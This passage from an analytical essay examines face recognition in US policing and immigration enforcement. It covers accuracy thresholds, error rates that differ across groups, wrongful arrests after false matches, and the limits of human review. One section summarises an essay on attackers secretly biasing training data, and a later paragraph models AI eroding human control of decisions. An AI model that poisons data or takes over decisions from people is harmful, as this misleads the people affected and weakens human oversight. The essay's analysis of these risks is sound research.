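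Other technologies in the survey have raised similar problems. ICE officers have reportedly scanned license plates at random despite the department's privacy limits (Immigration Analytics, *ICE License Plate Readers*, 2026). Cushing (2026) discusses a 404 Media investigation into Border Patrol units that analyze Americans' financial activity and tell local police whom to pull over, even when they don't suspect the driver of a specific crime. This practice resembles the least popular use in RAND's survey and relies on the kind of data Boudreaux and colleagues advised the department to be careful about.

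These developments weaken the argument that slow government gives the public time to be heard. Rules made Yeung and Boudreaux wait 15 months for permission to survey people about face recognition. But according to a fact sheet from the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, the department sent Mobile Fortify into the field while it was still a test version. An agency that can drop its own rules for a new technology can deploy it quickly, whatever the public thinks.

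## Face recognition, deliberate bias and the case for human judgment

People can't refuse a scan by Mobile Fortify, the immigration agents' face-scanning app, which looks for their face among a huge number of stored images. In their 2020 report on face recognition, Yeung and colleagues linked these two features to low accuracy and high privacy risk.

### Consent and comparison

The 2020 report sorts face recognition systems by whether the person consents and by what the software compares. Some systems compare two images to verify an identity, as when a phone checks that its owner is holding it. Others compare one or more faces with many stored images to identify someone, as when police look for a suspect among driver's license photos.

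| Example | Accuracy | Privacy risk |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a passport at a border | Highest | Lowest |
| Screening for visas | Medium | Low |
| Identifying detainees | Medium | High |
| Picking faces out of an airport crowd | Lowest | High |

The team defined privacy as a person's ability to control information about them, so consent lowers the privacy risk almost by definition. Its effect on accuracy is less direct. People who agree to a scan usually face the camera in decent light, but police can get equally good pictures without consent by photographing people after an arrest. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests the software on such mugshots. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that by 2025, the best system missed a correct match only about once in every 2,000 searches of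 a set of 1.6 million mugshots. Image quality therefore probably predicts accuracy better than consent does.

Yeung and colleagues also concluded that every system requires a trade-off between accuracy and privacy. This is hard to reconcile with their ranking, in which the most accurate systems pose the least privacy risk. The trade-off makes more sense within a single system, where an agency might improve its matches by keeping more photos of each person.

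The red flags the team identified in its case studies include using images for an unexpected purpose, capturing them without consent, training the software on poor data, and giving people no accessible way to correct a wrong match. Human interpretation of the results is also a red flag, because people can introduce their own bias and may need the system to store full-face images for them to look at.

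### Data sets, watch lists and thresholds

Yeung and colleagues advised agencies to consider the size and makeup of their data sets, design watch lists that avoid bias, and find match thresholds that produce an acceptable rate of false matches.

Between 2012 and 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, mainly in stores in disproportionately non-white neighborhoods. Many of the pictures on its watch list were of poor quality, which probably contributed to the large number of false matches. Employees followed, confronted and searched customers, including an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators later banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

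A threshold determines how similar two faces must be before the software declares a match. If police search for one face among a million and the software wrongly matches one pair of faces in 1,000, the search returns about 1,000 innocent people. A stricter threshold that allows one false match in a million cuts that to about one. But the software then misses more true matches, since two photos of the same person can look different. At that setting, the best system in March 2026 missed one true match in 500 when comparing mugshots. Comparing kiosk photos with visa photos raises the miss rate to about one in 30, and security footage is often much worse than a kiosk photo.

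The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, point out that false matches also become more likely as the database or the number of searches grows. At a false match rate of one in a million, searching all 1.2 billion images available to Mobile Fortify would produce about 1,200 false matches, so a search that large needs a far stricter threshold.

When the culprit isn't in the database, every match is wrong. If police run 1,000 searches of a million faces at the stricter setting, and the culprit is in the database half the time, they get about 499 true matches and 1,000 false ones, so only a third are right. The best software can do far better with good photos. In the 2025 mugshot test, it wrongly identified someone in about one search in 300.

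Police may not use a strict threshold, however. An operator can usually set a threshold and the number of top matches to return, as Britain's National Physical Laboratory explains in a test report (NPL (2025)). With a loose threshold, the software can return a long list of faces that look only somewhat like the person in the photo. The ACLU ran Amazon's software at its default threshold of 80%, and it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots. Amazon replied that it recommended 99% for police work. Neither number is the probability that a match is correct, although an officer could easily read it that way.

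One threshold can also produce very different error rates across groups. In NIST's tests, the top system in March 2025 wrongly matched about one pair in 50 among West African women over 65, compared with one in 15,000 among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. Estimates for such narrow groups are noisy, and the chief scientist of a leading face recognition company puts the racial gap in practice at a factor of about 1.5. Still, an agency that wants an acceptable rate of false matches needs to check the rate separately for each group.

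### Bias that someone intends

In a 2018 essay in *Scientific American*, Yeung considers people who want an AI system to treat groups unequally, and warns that attackers could secretly introduce bias into the data a system learns from. A lender or employer could use a biased algorithm to disguise discrimination, and a hate group could cite one to justify excluding people. A company might release skewed data, hoping that competitors would train on it and spoil their own products. Foreign governments could use the same method to undermine another government's legitimacy or sharpen public divisions.

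Such an attack could be simple because many data sets are already biased. An attacker would only need to knowingly choose a flawed one, and could then plausibly call the result an accident. Yeung concludes that the motive may not matter, since any bias is a structural flaw in society's infrastructure. Yeung then discusses fixes that others had proposed for accidental bias, namely a more diverse workforce, more varied training data and more transparent algorithms, and mentions calls for legislators to oversee the technology.

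Yeung's essay shows that an attack is possible and would be hard to prove, but it gives no example of one, so it doesn't show how likely an attack is. The fixes would also work better against accidental bias than deliberate bias. Training in unconscious bias won't stop someone who is biased on purpose, and data can look balanced when it isn't. One data set included equal numbers of Caucasian, Indian, Asian and African faces, but later analysis found that the Asian and Indian faces consistently appeared larger.

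Yeung's closing advice to examine the outcomes algorithms produce is more promising. Testing a finished system on each group can reveal unfair results whatever caused them, unless the attacker has targeted cases that the test leaves out. But someone can deliberately use face recognition to discriminate without tampering with the software, by filling a watch list with people from one group or putting cameras only in certain neighborhoods. A test of the software alone would not reveal this.

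### What Yeung asks people to do

Most of the human judgment in these two works comes before or after the software makes a match. Agencies should choose the data, watch lists and thresholds, and make strict rules about who can use the system. According to Biometric Update, the 2020 team also said leaders and staff should understand the technology's problems, and that finding privacy and bias issues early makes the risks easier to reduce. The 2018 essay argues that society should keep examining how it uses algorithms.

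Neither the essay nor the main recommendations of the 2020 report say that a person should check each result or be able to override it. These works therefore don't support the common view that AI is safe enough as long as a human makes the final decision. Wrongful arrests are a good test of that view, because a human always makes the final decision to arrest.

### How human review fails

As of March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after false face matches. Lawyers for Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, put the number at 15 in a complaint filed that June, *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026).

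Police accused Dillon of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's more than 300 miles from his home, in a city he says he had never visited. Software had listed him as a possible match for a man in grainy security footage. According to the complaint, the officer's warrant application didn't mention that the suspect was reportedly a regular customer, or that a search of license plate records indicated that Dillon's vehicles weren't in the area. A witness who hadn't seen the crime picked Dillon out of a set of photos. He spent a night in jail and was prosecuted for months before the case collapsed.

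The department's policy already required officers to treat matches only as leads. So did the policy in Florence, Kentucky, according to Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested for check fraud in 2024 after a false match. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge let Osorio's lawsuit proceed against the detective, who denies wrongdoing. The judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI." The judge also saw good reason to think that the warrant would have failed if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. The person who approves a warrant is another human reviewer, but can't question a weakness that the detective leaves out.

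In more than half of the 15 cases, a witness chose the wrong person from a photo lineup. Dillon's lawyers explain why such a choice doesn't independently confirm the software's match. The software searches for the face most like the culprit's, so any innocent person it finds will resemble the culprit. Police then fill the lineup with people who resemble that innocent person, but these people will usually look less like the culprit. A witness who picks the face closest to the culprit's will choose the software's candidate, even if that person is innocent.

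The earlier example, in which police had 499 true matches and 1,000 false ones, shows how much this matters. Suppose a professional examiner compares the faces and is wrong 30% of the time, about the average error rate the complaint gives for examiners on simulated tasks. Suppose a witness then picks the remaining candidates from lineups 90% of the time, whether or not they are guilty. Alternatively, suppose that instead of holding a lineup, a detective checks evidence unrelated to the person's face, such as where they were that day, and that this clears 95% of innocent people but also 5% of culprits.

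| Stage | Culprits still suspected | Innocent people still suspected | Share who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software finds matches | 499 | 1,000 | 33% |
| Examiner compares the faces | 349 | 300 | 54% |
| Examiner, then lineup | 314 | 270 | 54% |
| Examiner, then independent evidence | 332 | 15 | 96% |

The lineup adds a second human reviewer but doesn't change the share of suspects who are guilty. Independent evidence rules out nearly all the innocent people, but 15 of them remain under suspicion, so even this wouldn't justify arresting everyone left.

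We can't work out from the known cases how often human review fails. When a detective rejects a false match, there is no arrest to report, and some wrongful arrests may never become public. Christopher Gatlin was arrested in St. Louis in 2021 and spent 17 months in jail, but his case became public only in 2025. The known cases should also be compared with the many arrests police have made with the help of face recognition. New York's police made 2,878 in the first five years they used it.

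The cases show that a written rule isn't enough. New York police treat face recognition matches only as leads and have a special unit to review them, but they still arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had described.

### When people improve on AI

Experiments on other tasks also give reason for doubt. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI, and the two working together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to hurt performance on decision tasks, and it helped more on tasks that involved creating something. It also helped when people were better than the AI, and hurt when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has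 improved a great deal since then. If the pattern still holds, simply adding a human reviewer will help with fewer and fewer decisions.

The Federation of American Scientists reaches a similar conclusion about face recognition. Some research finds that current software recognizes faces more accurately than the typical person, and that adding a less accurate human reviewer can make the results worse. The software tends to make mistakes on hard cases, where people make mistakes too. People are also worse at recognizing faces of other races, so a reviewer may share the software's bias. A reviewer may also accept whatever the software suggests, as in the chatbot experiments.

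People wouldn't necessarily do better without AI. *Advancing Equitable Decisionmaking for the Department of Defense* (Cabreros, Snoke and colleagues, 2023) considers algorithms that help the military make personnel decisions. It does not treat human-only decisions as preferable, because an organization can audit an algorithm and constrain it to meet fairness goals, which is much harder to do with a person.

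Defenders of human review can reply that a reviewer who sees only what the software saw has little to add, but a detective can find out much more. Police detained Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. Security footage showed that the suspect wasn't pregnant, which a detective could notice without any skill at comparing faces.

This reply seems right, but it applies only if reviewers have time to look for other evidence and the authority to reject a match. An agent who scans someone on the street has little chance to check their story. Rite Aid didn't warn its employees that alerts could be false. New York's special unit can refuse to search with a bad photo, but investigators in some other places have run their own searches without supervision.

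Reviewers also need a reason to disagree with the software, and lawsuits may provide one. The judge in Osorio's case refused to give the detective automatic immunity at this stage. Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother who spent nearly six months in jail over a false match, is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

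Some places now require independent evidence. Detroit, where police made three of the known wrongful arrests, requires it before officers can put the software's candidate in a lineup. Under a model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet, investigators must use other evidence to establish that the person is the perpetrator. Maryland law requires "additional, independently obtained evidence," and the ACLU of Maryland urged the state police to specify that a lineup alone doesn't count. The known wrongful arrests are too few to show whether such rules work, but the rules address the mistake many of those cases share.

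### RAND's newer advice

Other RAND researchers have said more than Yeung about the people who use AI's output. In *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025) told the US Air Force that intelligence analysts can anticipate AI's errors if they understand the limits of its training data. They also recommended a plan to keep analysts' skills from declining as AI does more of the work. The first point applies easily to policing, where an examiner who knows that the software makes more errors on blurry or angled photos can discard a match before anyone acts on it.

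In *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice*, Warren, Ballard and Anderson (2026) say that algorithms alone should never determine guilt, charges or sentences. That rule wouldn't have prevented the wrongful arrests, since people approved all of them. They also want criminal justice workers to learn how to challenge AI's recommendations, and defense lawyers to have full access to any AI that informed a prosecutor's or court's decision. Those measures might have helped more. Jacksonville police arrested Willie Allen Lynch over a $50 drug sale after a low-confidence match in 2015, and he couldn't get enough evidence before trial to contest the match.

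In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) model mathematically how people can lose control of group decisions. This can happen when fewer people take part, when AI systems gain decision-making power of their own, or when AI shapes which options reach the people who decide. Moon and Boudreaux recommend considering a minimum level of human participation in high-stakes decisions, and preserving the expertise people would need to take decisions back from AI.

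A photo lineup after a face search is a small example of AI shaping the options. The witness can choose any face, but the only suspect in the lineup came from the software's search. Requiring more people to take part wouldn't fix this, because a second witness would see the same photos. Moon and Boudreaux also propose testing how far AI shapes the options, which would be more useful.
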